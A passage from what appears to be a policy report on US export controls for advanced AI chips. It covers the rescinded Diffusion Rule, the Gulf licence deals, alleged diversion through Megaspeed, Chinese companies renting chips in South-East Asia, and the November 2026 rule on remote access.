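| National validated end user, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million per company per country | 100,000 | No |
| National validated end user, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 million per company per country | 269,900 | No |
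| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064 million per company per country | 319,900 | No |
| Universal validated end user | 7 percent of the company's total in one middle-tier country | Depends on the company | No |

Both kinds of validated company had to meet strict security conditions. Their data centres had to satisfy the US government's standards for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to check this every year. The server rooms could not have windows. Guards had to patrol day and night, unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. People who had worked for the Chinese government or military could not enter the data centre without an escort.

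The companies also had to stop relying on Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment. That would have been expensive for many companies in developing countries, where Huawei equipment is common. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) points out that applicants could not have ties to any military users, Chinese or otherwise. A company that did research with its own country's army might therefore not have qualified.

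National applicants had to give BIS a list of their customers and show that they could prove the chips had stayed in the country. The rule was less clear about the role of their governments. Under one passage, the United States "may" seek assurances from the host government, while another makes an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility.

The rule also limited what validated companies could do with the chips. They could not train the most advanced closed models outside the top tier, or rent chips in any country to a company from outside the top tier for training one. A closed model is one whose developer has not published its weights, the numbers set during training. The threshold started at 10^26 training operations and would rise as published models improved. Training India's EKA-1 took roughly an eightieth of the starting threshold. Companies could still rent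 out chips for running models, so the rule would not have affected most Indian and Kenyan developers.

### How the routes would have worked in Kenya

Before the Diffusion Rule, a cloud company based in Nairobi could buy any number of H100s without a licence.

The buyer could have used the low-volume exception for 1,500 chips. It would have had to sign a statement promising not to pass the chips on to forbidden users. The seller would have had to tell BIS before shipping them, as with any delivery of around 200 H100s or more.

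An order for 10,000 chips would have needed a licence. The seller would have sent BIS a purchase order with the application, and BIS would have presumed approval if Kenya still had room under its cap, a fifth of which this order would have used. BIS planned to count chips against the cap once it had licensed them, so an approved project could use part of the cap before it had any chips. Requiring a purchase order and limiting licences to one year would have made it harder for a company to reserve chips for a data centre it might never build.

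To get 60,000 chips, the company would have had to become a national validated end user. Its limit in late 2025 would have been about 100,000, but it would have needed the security measures, the list of customers and probably an agreement between Nairobi and Washington. It could instead have rented capacity from an American hyperscaler in Kenya without using any of the country's cap.

The chip limit for the Microsoft and G42 project in Kenya would have depended on who owned the chips. At Cassava's 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, the first 100 megawatts would have powered about 40,000 GPUs and the full campus about 400,000. If Microsoft had owned and run them as a universal validated end user, it would have needed at least 5.7 million H100s worldwide to keep 400,000 in Kenya within the 7 percent limit. If G42 had owned them and Microsoft had run them, each company would have needed its own national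 authorisation for Kenya, and the limit for one company would never have reached 400,000. The companies had not announced who would own the chips, so outsiders could not have known which limit applied.

### Objections to the Diffusion Rule

NVIDIA opposed the rule when it came out, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The company had an interest in selling more chips, but cloud companies also objected to the rule. Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably take it over the 7 percent limit. An Oracle executive published several blog posts against the rule.

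CSIS expected Malaysia to lose the most. Malaysian data centres had about 100 megawatts of capacity in 2023, and SemiAnalysis projected 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, nearly half of it suitable for the newest AI chips. That half could power about 700,000 GPUs at 2.5 kilowatts each, which would be 14 times the ordinary cap even if all of them were H100s. India and Brazil also had plans far above the cap. Most of sub-Saharan Africa had nothing comparable to lose, at least by 2027.

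A local company waiting for approval might also have had to keep paying for an empty building, so CSIS expected many developers to lease their space to American hyperscalers instead. The rule would have brought chips to developing countries but left less of the business to local companies. This seems a more serious objection for countries like Kenya than the size of the cap.

CSIS also expected Poland and the Baltic states, all close American allies, to feel slighted by their place in the middle tier. It thought India and the Gulf states would accept the rule in public while looking for ways to rely less on American technology. They might work together on simpler chips of their own or make more use of openly published models, many of them Chinese. The rule did not last long enough to test these predictions.

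Supporters had some good answers. The rule did not cut most countries off, and the exception for small orders covered nearly everything a university or start-up would need. The rule even made buying chips easier in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, where companies had previously needed a licence for every purchase. BIS argued that a three-year plan would make the limits predictable. China had too few chips to replace American supplies on a large scale.

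Defenders also pointed out that the United States already had more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity and the top tier as a whole had more than three-quarters, so the 50 and 25 percent limits looked close to what companies were already doing. But those figures are for the whole industry, and the limits could still hurt a company like Oracle that had planned to put an unusually large share of its chips in one country, or a country like Malaysia that had attracted several such companies.

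CSIS thought the Trump administration would probably keep the rule and expand it. It did the opposite within four months.

### The decision of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and planned to rescind and replace it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule would have held back American innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The administration still wanted to keep the technology away from adversaries.

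The older controls stayed in force. Companies in most of the Middle East still needed licences, as did companies from restricted countries, wherever they operated. But a Kenyan or Indian company could again buy chips without a limit on quantity, and the 7 percent limit on American cloud companies was gone.

BIS issued three pieces of guidance at the same time. One warned about Huawei's Ascend chips, and another gave American companies a list of warning signs for diversion and suggested checks on buyers. The third concerned companies that train AI models for Chinese customers, and was probably the most important for data centres in developing countries.

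The rules did not forbid all training of AI models for Chinese customers. According to Mondaq, a supplier could break the rules by providing chips if it knew that a cloud company would use them to train a model for a Chinese customer and that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Mondaq also described any training for a Chinese customer as a warning sign that called for further checks. A cloud company in Malaysia might therefore have to ask customers what a model was for. Customers may not want to reveal this, and an outsider can hardly verify it.

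BIS could also go further and put a foreign company on the Entity List for this kind of training even if the company had broken no export rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. A cloud company that depends on American chips would have good reason to avoid that risk. But the guidance set no limit on how much computing power a Chinese customer could rent for ordinary commercial work.

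### Case-by-case deals with the Gulf

The government now negotiated with individual countries instead of setting one cap for all. The largest early deals were in the Gulf, where buyers had needed licences since 2023. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips.

By CSIS's conversion, 35,000 GB300s equal about 133,000 H100s. Each licence therefore allowed more than two and a half times the Diffusion Rule's cap for a whole country. It also exceeded the limit for a national validated end user at the end of 2025, which was about 100,000 H100s. Under the old schedule, G42 and Humain would have had to wait until the second quarter of 2026 to install that many.

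The department made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements but gave no details in its announcement. Mondaq had reported in May that licences for the Middle East usually banned companies headquartered in China from using the chips, either in person or over a network. If the Gulf licences followed this practice, G42 could not rent its new chips to a Chinese company. A Malaysian company that needed no licence was not bound by such a condition. The United States therefore had the most control over remote access in countries where buyers needed licences, and much less in some of the places where Chinese companies were already renting space.

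The new approach had mixed effects on developing countries. Countries like Kenya and India had easier access than they would have had under the Diffusion Rule. But a small company in Central Asia lost the prospect of a published allowance that it could use without negotiating. It still needed a licence, and it had much less to offer the US government than the UAE or Saudi Arabia did.

### The guidance of 2026

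BIS relaxed its policy on some chips for China and Macau in January 2026, but it kept the presumption of denial for companies from restricted countries that were located elsewhere (Federal Register, 2026). A Chinese company could therefore have a better chance of getting certain chips for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Johor.

The Diffusion Rule was meanwhile still part of the regulations. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, considered whether BIS could stop enforcing it. BIS argued that its non-enforcement policy only explained how it would use its enforcement powers. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the policy was a rule, which BIS had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. The decision did not restore the caps, because GAO cannot force BIS to enforce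 a rule. BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November.

By then the unfinished repeal had caused confusion about the rules for Chinese companies abroad. The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for these companies into its worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, some exporters asked whether selling the best chips to a Chinese-owned company in, say, Malaysia still required a licence.

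BIS answered on 31 May (Rosenbaum and Levitt, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that the licence requirement had never stopped applying. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added on 17 June that the requirement covers servers and other products containing the chips, so a seller could not avoid it by delivering complete machines.

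The guidance went further than the 2023 rule, which applied only when the seller knew that the chips were for a restricted-country company. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that the relocated requirement has no such condition. A seller can break it without knowing who owns the customer. This gives distributors in countries like Malaysia a strong reason to identify a customer's ultimate parent, but it could also make them refuse honest customers with complicated ownership.

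BIS was more lenient towards data centres that already had the chips. "Bona fide operators" could continue to use and service them "until further notice", as long as they followed the other export rules. Rosenbaum and Levitt note that BIS did not define a bona fide operator or say when it might issue further guidance. A Malaysian data centre that had bought chips during the year of confusion could keep running them, but its owner could not know for how long.

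## How have restricted users reached chips held in third countries?

Chinese companies have reached restricted AI chips in two ways that people often confuse. One is diversion, in which a buyer in another country illegally ships the chips on to China without the required American licence. The other is renting, in which a Chinese company uses the chips over a network while they stay in a data centre in Malaysia or Japan. Renting was largely lawful until November 2026 because BIS had treated it as a service outside its rules.

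The law on renting is less clear if a Chinese company pays for the chips before, say, a Malaysian cloud company orders them. If the Chinese company is the real buyer, exporting the chips without a licence may have been illegal, even if they never leave Malaysia.

A company that rented chips where no rule forbade it did not violate the export controls, but American politicians tend to treat such rentals as part of the same problem as smuggling. At a hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott listed smuggling, intermediaries and remote access as ways to "evade or outright violate" the controls, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

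### What Megaspeed bought, and for whom

US investigators suspect Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, of diverting NVIDIA chips to China. Reporters have also found signs that it rented chips to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Megaspeed denies breaking any law.

Megaspeed began in 2015 as the foreign arm of a Shenzhen games developer, according to CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China*. In March 2023, a shell company bearing the Chinese name of businesswoman Alice Huang bought and renamed it, and Huang became managing director. Megaspeed set up a Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix. Over the next three years, the two companies bought $4.8 billion of NVIDIA equipment, a figure based on New York Times reporting.

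Other counts divide the purchases differently. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates* reports that the Financial Times found trade data showing that Speedmatrix alone imported $4.6 billion of hardware from one American server maker between December 2024 and December 2025. The US government had opened its inquiry into Megaspeed by then, so most of the equipment seems to have arrived while the company was under investigation.

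Reuters obtained records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 worth $13.3 billion, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia AI chip contracts*. That total includes deposits, loans and data-centre agreements, so it can't be compared with the import figures. Some of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. They include a refundable $2.12 billion deposit for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100.

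Both entries work out at about $3.45 million per system. If the systems were alike, the deposit covered roughly the full price of the machines. Speedmatrix had also pledged equipment to Apex as security in June 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*. This arrangement looks more like a company financing its own hardware than a customer renting by the hour. But it doesn't establish who legally bought the machines, and the contract records don't show who used the computing power or whether any hardware went to China. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

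Five people familiar with the arrangement told the New York Times that Speedmatrix ran NVIDIA chips for Alibaba at YTL's data centre in Johor. According to *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*, Alibaba promised to become a customer, Megaspeed used that promise to raise money for the chips, and YTL housed them, which let Alibaba and its own customers use them from China.

YTL called reports that its data centres had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue", according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. It said it provided only colocation and complied with Malaysian law and US trade controls. The denial and the allegation could both be true, because the New York Times' sources described remote use of a tenant's chips, which stayed in Johor.

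### Did Megaspeed's chips go to China?

The most serious allegation is a report by the news site The Information that Alice Huang helped to move about 240,000 restricted chips into China, mostly H100s and the newer H200s, through a network that bought $7.5 billion of GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* repeats both figures, while CBS News attributes the 240,000 to US investigators. Neither explains how the chips were counted.

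Dividing $7.5 billion by 240,000 gives $31,250 per chip, a believable price for an H100, but it suggests that the estimate treats everything the network bought as having gone to China. The New York Times' sources say that some of Megaspeed's chips were running in Johor, so the 240,000 may include chips that never left South-East Asia.

The physical evidence is only suggestive. In 2024 an American official visited a Malaysian data centre and found Megaspeed's equipment still in boxes, according to Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang*. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later told the Senate that data centres often leave servers boxed for weeks or months, but also that NVIDIA had the impression Megaspeed didn't want it to inspect all the boxes. Indonesian police reportedly raided a Megaspeed subsidiary in 2026 and found racks with the GPUs missing, but this doesn't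 show where the GPUs went.

Chinese financial records come closer to showing that AI hardware is in China. Reuters found that companies linked to Alice Huang had raised money there against AI servers and modules worth $270 million, many of them registered at a Shanghai data centre, as Saha reports in *Alice Huang-linked firms reportedly raised financing against $270 million in AI servers*. One agreement covers 1,024 processors with a combined speed of 989 petaflops, or about 966 trillion operations a second each. That is close to the H100's 16-bit speed of about 990 trillion, but the H800 is about as fast, and Chinese companies could legally buy it until November 2023. The records don't show how the servers reached China or whether they contained restricted chips.

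At the December hearing, Jensen Huang acknowledged that computers with NVIDIA chips had been smuggled into China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He told the senators that NVIDIA was still investigating Megaspeed's alleged part in the smuggling but had found no proof of it.

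NVIDIA put Megaspeed on an internal no-sale list in June 2025. But shipping records show that more than $800 million of NVIDIA hardware reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. NVIDIA has not explained why the hardware reached the subsidiary after the listing.

### How the authorities responded

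The US Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for its sales records in May 2025. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), and was still pursuing it in December 2026.

Singapore looked into the narrower question of whether companies had falsely declared where servers were going. Park reports in *Asian governments react to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's exit* that police took Alice Huang's passport in June 2025. In February 2026 they found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences over the suspected false declarations. They warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role at Megaspeed, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering the country. The finding does not clear Megaspeed. In November 2026 Singapore was still investigating the company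 and six other people, and it complained that American authorities had given it little help.

Megaspeed says that BIS, NVIDIA and Malaysia's trade ministry all inspected it and found no violations. The ministry denies ever having cleared Megaspeed's subsidiary, Speedmatrix, and says it is checking with customs whether the subsidiary re-exported any chips (The Korea Times, *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*, 2026). Speedmatrix did not need a permit to import the chips, but since July 2025 it would have needed one to export them. Three days before the ministry's statement, the minister had said there was no credible evidence to justify an investigation.

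On 23 November 2026, BIS put seven companies on the Entity List, including Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and Apex. It cited a significant risk of diversion, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. BIS can list a company without a conviction, so the listing doesn't establish that Megaspeed smuggled anything. BIS will by default deny licences to supply the listed companies with American goods, and Malaysia plans to advise its data centres not to host or serve them.

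Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, thinks Megaspeed's listing changes little for chips made in Taiwan, because BIS did not extend it to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that one of the foreign direct product rules already covers advanced AI chips, which seems right.

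### Renting within the rules

In the largest reported lease, Tencent, a Chinese internet company, agreed to rent about 100,000 advanced chips from Oracle for five years, in several South-East Asian data centres, for an estimated $7 billion. Nobody had accused either company of smuggling. Oracle cancelled the contract after American officials raised concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Oracle scraps US$7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent, FT Says*. These details come from the Financial Times. Neither company has confirmed them, and Reuters could not immediately verify the cancellation, as Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026) notes.

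Tencent would have had more than twice as many chips as India's entire subsidised pool. Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* reports that Tencent was going to pay about 30 percent, or $2.1 billion, in advance. Such assured income, which Microsoft and G42 failed to get in Kenya, helps explain why data centres in the region want Chinese customers.

The lease was legal under the rules then in force, so the government relied on persuasion to stop it. Chinese officials had their own objections, and reportedly asked Tencent to support chips made in China. In November 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba still had large leases with American providers, and Oracle was one of ByteDance's main suppliers in Asia.

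Chinese companies also rent chips in rich countries. Tencent is reportedly the main user of 15,000 Blackwell chips bought by the Japanese company Datasection. Some of the chips are near Osaka, and Datasection planned a second site in Sydney. ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300* reports that Datasection refers only to a "major customer" and says the US Commerce Department and NVIDIA approved its use of the chips.

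Malaysia is the most important developing country for this trade. About half of its 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to industry estimates reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. At the 2.5 kilowatts per GPU that Cassava expects, that half could power 280,000 GPUs. The true number must be lower, because data centres also run ordinary servers for shopping, video and storage. No official figure exists to check the industry estimate, since Malaysian rules do not require data centres to reveal their end users.

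NVIDIA's new cap limits Chinese business to 49 percent of the services its cloud partners offer. This would force a change on a company with one dominant Chinese customer, as Megaspeed is said to have had. It would have much less effect on Malaysia as a whole if Chinese customers already take about half the capacity there. Because the cap is a share rather than a fixed amount, a partner with 100,000 chips could still rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, and more if it expanded.

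Renting leaves the United States with more control than smuggling does. Oracle could cancel Tencent's lease, but the US government cannot shut off a chip that has been smuggled into Shanghai. But a Chinese company can train a model just as well on rented chips, and it can legally rent very large numbers of them. Stopping all smuggling would therefore not be enough to limit how much computing power Chinese developers have.

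### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Nobody has a reliable total for smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide mostly because outsiders can observe so little of the trade. The Information's figure of 240,000 chips for one network over three years would average 80,000 a year, more than half of the middle estimate for the whole trade. That is possible, but it needs better evidence than anyone has published.

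Criminal cases give a firmer but much smaller number. The US Justice Department has brought about half a dozen smuggling cases against NVIDIA customers, according to *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* (The Business Times). In one, Operation Gatekeeper, the owner of a Houston company pleaded guilty (Savov, *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*). The table also includes cases outside the United States.

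| Date | Place | Case | Reported value | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Singapore | Three men accused of false statements about NVIDIA equipment sent to Malaysia | Not given | Arrested |
| December 2025 | United States | Operation Gatekeeper, over H100s and H200s bound for China | At least $160 million | One guilty plea, two men detained |
| March 2026 | United States | Three people tied to the server maker Super Micro, over servers sent to China | $510 million | Charged |
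| August 2026 | Taiwan | Nine people, including an NVIDIA employee, over 74 Blackwell servers | Nearly $40 million | Charged |
| October 2026 | Malaysia | 30 AI servers found at Kuala Lumpur airport | About $12 million | Seized by customs |

The American and Taiwanese cases in the table add up to about $710 million, less than a tenth of the $7.5 billion that The Information reported for one network. Most of these charges are still unproven, and prosecutors find only some of the smuggling, so the sum is a poor measure of total smuggling.

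Foreign prosecutors also face the difficulty that breaking American export rules isn't necessarily a crime in their own country. When Taiwan made its first arrests for chip smuggling in May 2026, sending AI chips to China without permission was not a crime under Taiwanese law. Prosecutors could charge the suspects only with document fraud, according to The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*. What American rules prohibit can also change. On the day the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump said he would let NVIDIA sell H200s to selected Chinese customers.

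Sales figures are a poor way to estimate smuggling. Customers with Singapore billing addresses provided 18 percent of NVIDIA's revenue in its 2025 financial year, but shipments to Singapore were worth less than 2 percent. The start-up founder Allen Au, writing in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, asks where the chips went. NVIDIA says customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices, so most of the gap could be ordinary accounting. When NVIDIA later sorted the same year's sales by the location of customers' headquarters, the figure for China and Hong Kong rose from $17.1 billion to $25 billion. The change shows that billing addresses can be a very poor guide to who the customers are, but it doesn't show where they put the chips.

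### Trading hubs and poor countries

Nearly all known cases involve a few busy trading centres. Singapore, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Japan are rich, and the Houston network operated from warehouses in the United States. Among developing countries, Malaysia appears most often by far, followed by Indonesia and Thailand, where Megaspeed had subsidiaries. The Financial Times also linked Megaspeed's alleged supply network to Cambodia's Prince Group, which denies having any illicit network, according to The Business Times' *Alice Huang’s links to the chip underworld*. That connection is through people and money, and nobody has reported a large stock of chips in Cambodia.

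None of these cases involves an African or South Asian country. There are good reasons to expect this pattern, although investigators may also have looked harder in South-East Asia. Renting chips on Tencent's scale requires huge data centres with plenty of electricity, which Malaysia has and most poor countries lack. Large-scale diversion requires a place where an order for thousands of chips looks normal. An order for 50,000 chips from an unknown company in Ghana would raise questions that the same order from Johor might not.

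## What does the US rule of November 2026 on remote access require?

On 15 November 2026, BIS released "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", a rule that limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. It took effect four days later. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives companies from restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. They also need licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the end users are.

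The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule as an interim final rule, which binds companies at once, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) notes that agencies usually reserve interim final rules for cases where waiting would do harm. In its announcement, BIS attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a BIS rule. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that government agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

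The rule also rescinds the Diffusion Rule, ending its country tiers, national caps, low-volume exception, special approvals for data centres and control on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. A cloud company in Kenya or India can still buy any number of chips, but it has to be much more careful about whom it rents them to. According to a second article in the National Law Review (2026), BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so an AI chip made in Taiwan remains subject to US export controls after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server.

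### The threshold

The new worldwide control is in section 744.24 of the export regulations. It applies when a data centre gives restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", which is the sum of the chips' individual TPP scores. Only the capacity that serves those companies counts, so a data centre with 100,000 chips could stay under the threshold if all its customers were Indian hospitals and Brazilian banks.

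It takes 758 H100s to exceed 12 million TPP, which is 38 percent of the capacity of a 2,000-chip cluster. Fewer chips are needed if they are newer. NVIDIA's B200, from the Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them would exceed the threshold, or 17 percent of the capacity of a 2,000-chip cluster. The TPP scores in the table come from the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

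| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Share of a 2,000-chip cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 38% |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 29% |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 17% |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 11% |

NVIDIA also sells its newest chips in racks of 72. A Chinese company could rent four racks of B200s, but not five, without taking the data centre over the threshold.

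WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, because the Diffusion Rule would have let a company import more than twice as much without a licence. The comparison is a little misleading, because the old allowance applied to everything a company imported under it, while the new threshold excludes all capacity that serves other customers. Still, the new threshold is low enough to affect small data centres. At the 2.5 kilowatts per GPU that Cassava expects, 758 H100s would need less than 2 megawatts, whereas in May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at sites above 10 megawatts.

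The threshold measures speed, not the total amount of computing. A Chinese company could apparently rent 757 H100s continuously for years. At the pace DeepSeek reported for V3, that many chips could train the same model in about five months. A training run of 10^26 operations would take them more than four years even at top speed. The threshold therefore makes it hard to train the largest models on rented chips at one site, but smaller models can still be trained this way.

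The control doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. It therefore doesn't stop a Chinese company that can no longer rent 5,000 chips in Johor from renting the same number in Virginia.

### Which sites and customers count

An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between "linked data centres". These are sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A company whose customers use its machines in Johannesburg and Nairobi as one pool would probably have to count both sites together towards the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the chips for restricted customers separate from their other chips.

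It is less clear whether chips rented by different customers count together. Suppose three unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 300 H100s from the same data centre. Together they exceed the threshold, but none comes close alone. WilmerHale describes the count as covering all the restricted companies at a site, while Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) treats the question as unresolved. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious operator would count all three companies' chips together.

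Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Sudan and Zimbabwe as well as China among the restricted countries, so a bank headquartered in Harare counts in the same way as one headquartered in Shanghai. Few companies in the poorer countries on the list are likely to need hundreds of H100s, but a data centre elsewhere in Africa still has to include these companies in its total.

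Indirect use counts too. BIS requires a licence if the supplier knows that a customer from an unrestricted country is training models for a company from a restricted country, helping it to train them or providing models to it. An Indian developer that rents 1,000 H100s in Mumbai to train a model for a client in Beijing could therefore take the data centre over the threshold. The part about providing models could cover much more. If the Indian developer trained a general model and sold access to thousands of businesses, one of which was Chinese, it is hard to tell how much of the cluster would count.

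### What sellers have to find out

A seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the data centre exceeds the threshold or will exceed it. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by choosing not to ask.

BIS expects the seller to find out how the data centre checks its customers and to be able to show officials this information. The central requirement, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), is that the checks cover "direct or indirect ownership or control" by people or companies from restricted countries. BIS added this so that companies couldn't escape the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary.

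If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use. The seller then has to resolve the doubt or get a licence before it ships anything. This puts honest companies that keep poor records in almost the same position as companies that are hiding a prohibited use. Colocation sites may find it especially hard to provide the information, because the landlord often doesn't know who is using a tenant's servers.

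Cloud companies may have to rewrite their contracts to get the information they need. Katten recommends that they ban resale to restricted-country companies and reserve the right to audit customers and cut them off. It also advises lenders to check borrowers' customers and to treat breaches as possible grounds for default. Those checks could make borrowing slower and more expensive for a local cloud partner that already pays high interest.

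The burden should be lighter for very small orders. A university in Ghana with 100 H100s and no linked sites cannot exceed the threshold even if it rents out every chip. But the seller still has to establish that the university has no linked sites, and may decide that a small sale is not worth the trouble.

### Chips that are already installed

A data centre can also need a licence long after its chips arrive. The 1,000 H100s near Nairobi, which an Irish company owns and a South African company operates, might at first serve only African customers. If the Vietnamese start-up with a parent in Shanghai then wanted to rent 800 of them, or about 12.7 million TPP, BIS would treat the new use as an in-country transfer, which needs a licence.

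The duty falls on whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner or the operator, even if that company had no part in the original export. The Irish and South African companies would need to settle in their contract who applies for the licence and who bears the loss if BIS refuses it. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers that ship without a licence must warn buyers that a later change of use may require one.

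Operators that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted-country companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS did not define "significant", but it seems to mean the 12 million threshold. Operators without a licence may "face future export restrictions". They must have the licence by the deadline, and it is unclear what happens to an operator that applied in time but is still waiting for an answer.

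BIS will consider applications case by case, so it may approve some. But Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS hasn't explained what criteria it will use. Without those criteria, an operator in Johor can't tell a lender how likely it is to keep its largest customer.

### BIS's new reading of the 2023 rule

The 2023 licence requirement applies to advanced chips supplied "for an entity" from a restricted country. In the new rule's introduction, BIS maintains that this always covered chips in a third country if a restricted-country company bought them, directly or indirectly, or used more than half of the data centre's computing power over a network. This claim about the past could cause more trouble than the new threshold.

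The older 50 percent test has no minimum size. If the Vietnamese start-up rented 600 of the 1,000 H100s near Nairobi, it would stay well below the new threshold, but by BIS's reading the chips would still have needed a licence because the start-up would be their main user. For H100s, the 50 percent test is stricter than the new threshold in any data centre with fewer than about 1,500 chips. It would also be slightly stricter for the 400 or so B300s that Stratos Lab is installing in South Africa, where a restricted customer could reach half the capacity before it reached the new threshold of 223 chips.

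BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier deployments "contestable", and the *National Law Review* is openly sarcastic about a ban that nobody had noticed for three years. The companies have a good argument. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces their position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. But BIS has a stronger case where a Chinese company effectively paid for the machines.

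Cloud companies with one dominant Chinese customer have to describe the arrangement to BIS if they want to keep that customer after February, and BIS may conclude that the arrangement was illegal from the start.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The new control does not apply to computing power that a data centre provides only for a "commercial recommender system". These systems rank, filter or suggest products and content, as TikTok does when it chooses the next video. A system that produces new text, images, video or software doesn't qualify. The supplier has to tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it gets and what checks the supplier has made.

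The exemption could be valuable to Chinese social media and shopping companies, which run recommender systems on a large scale. But they must use the exempt capacity only for these systems, and the same GPUs can also run a chatbot. A data centre operator that can't see what its customers are computing would have to rely largely on what they report.

Katten also found a contradiction in the rule. The regulation itself exempts recommender systems, but according to the introduction, operators that serve them can continue for 90 days and will then need a licence. The regulation would normally take precedence, though Katten recommends confirming with BIS before relying on the exemption.

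### Licences for five countries

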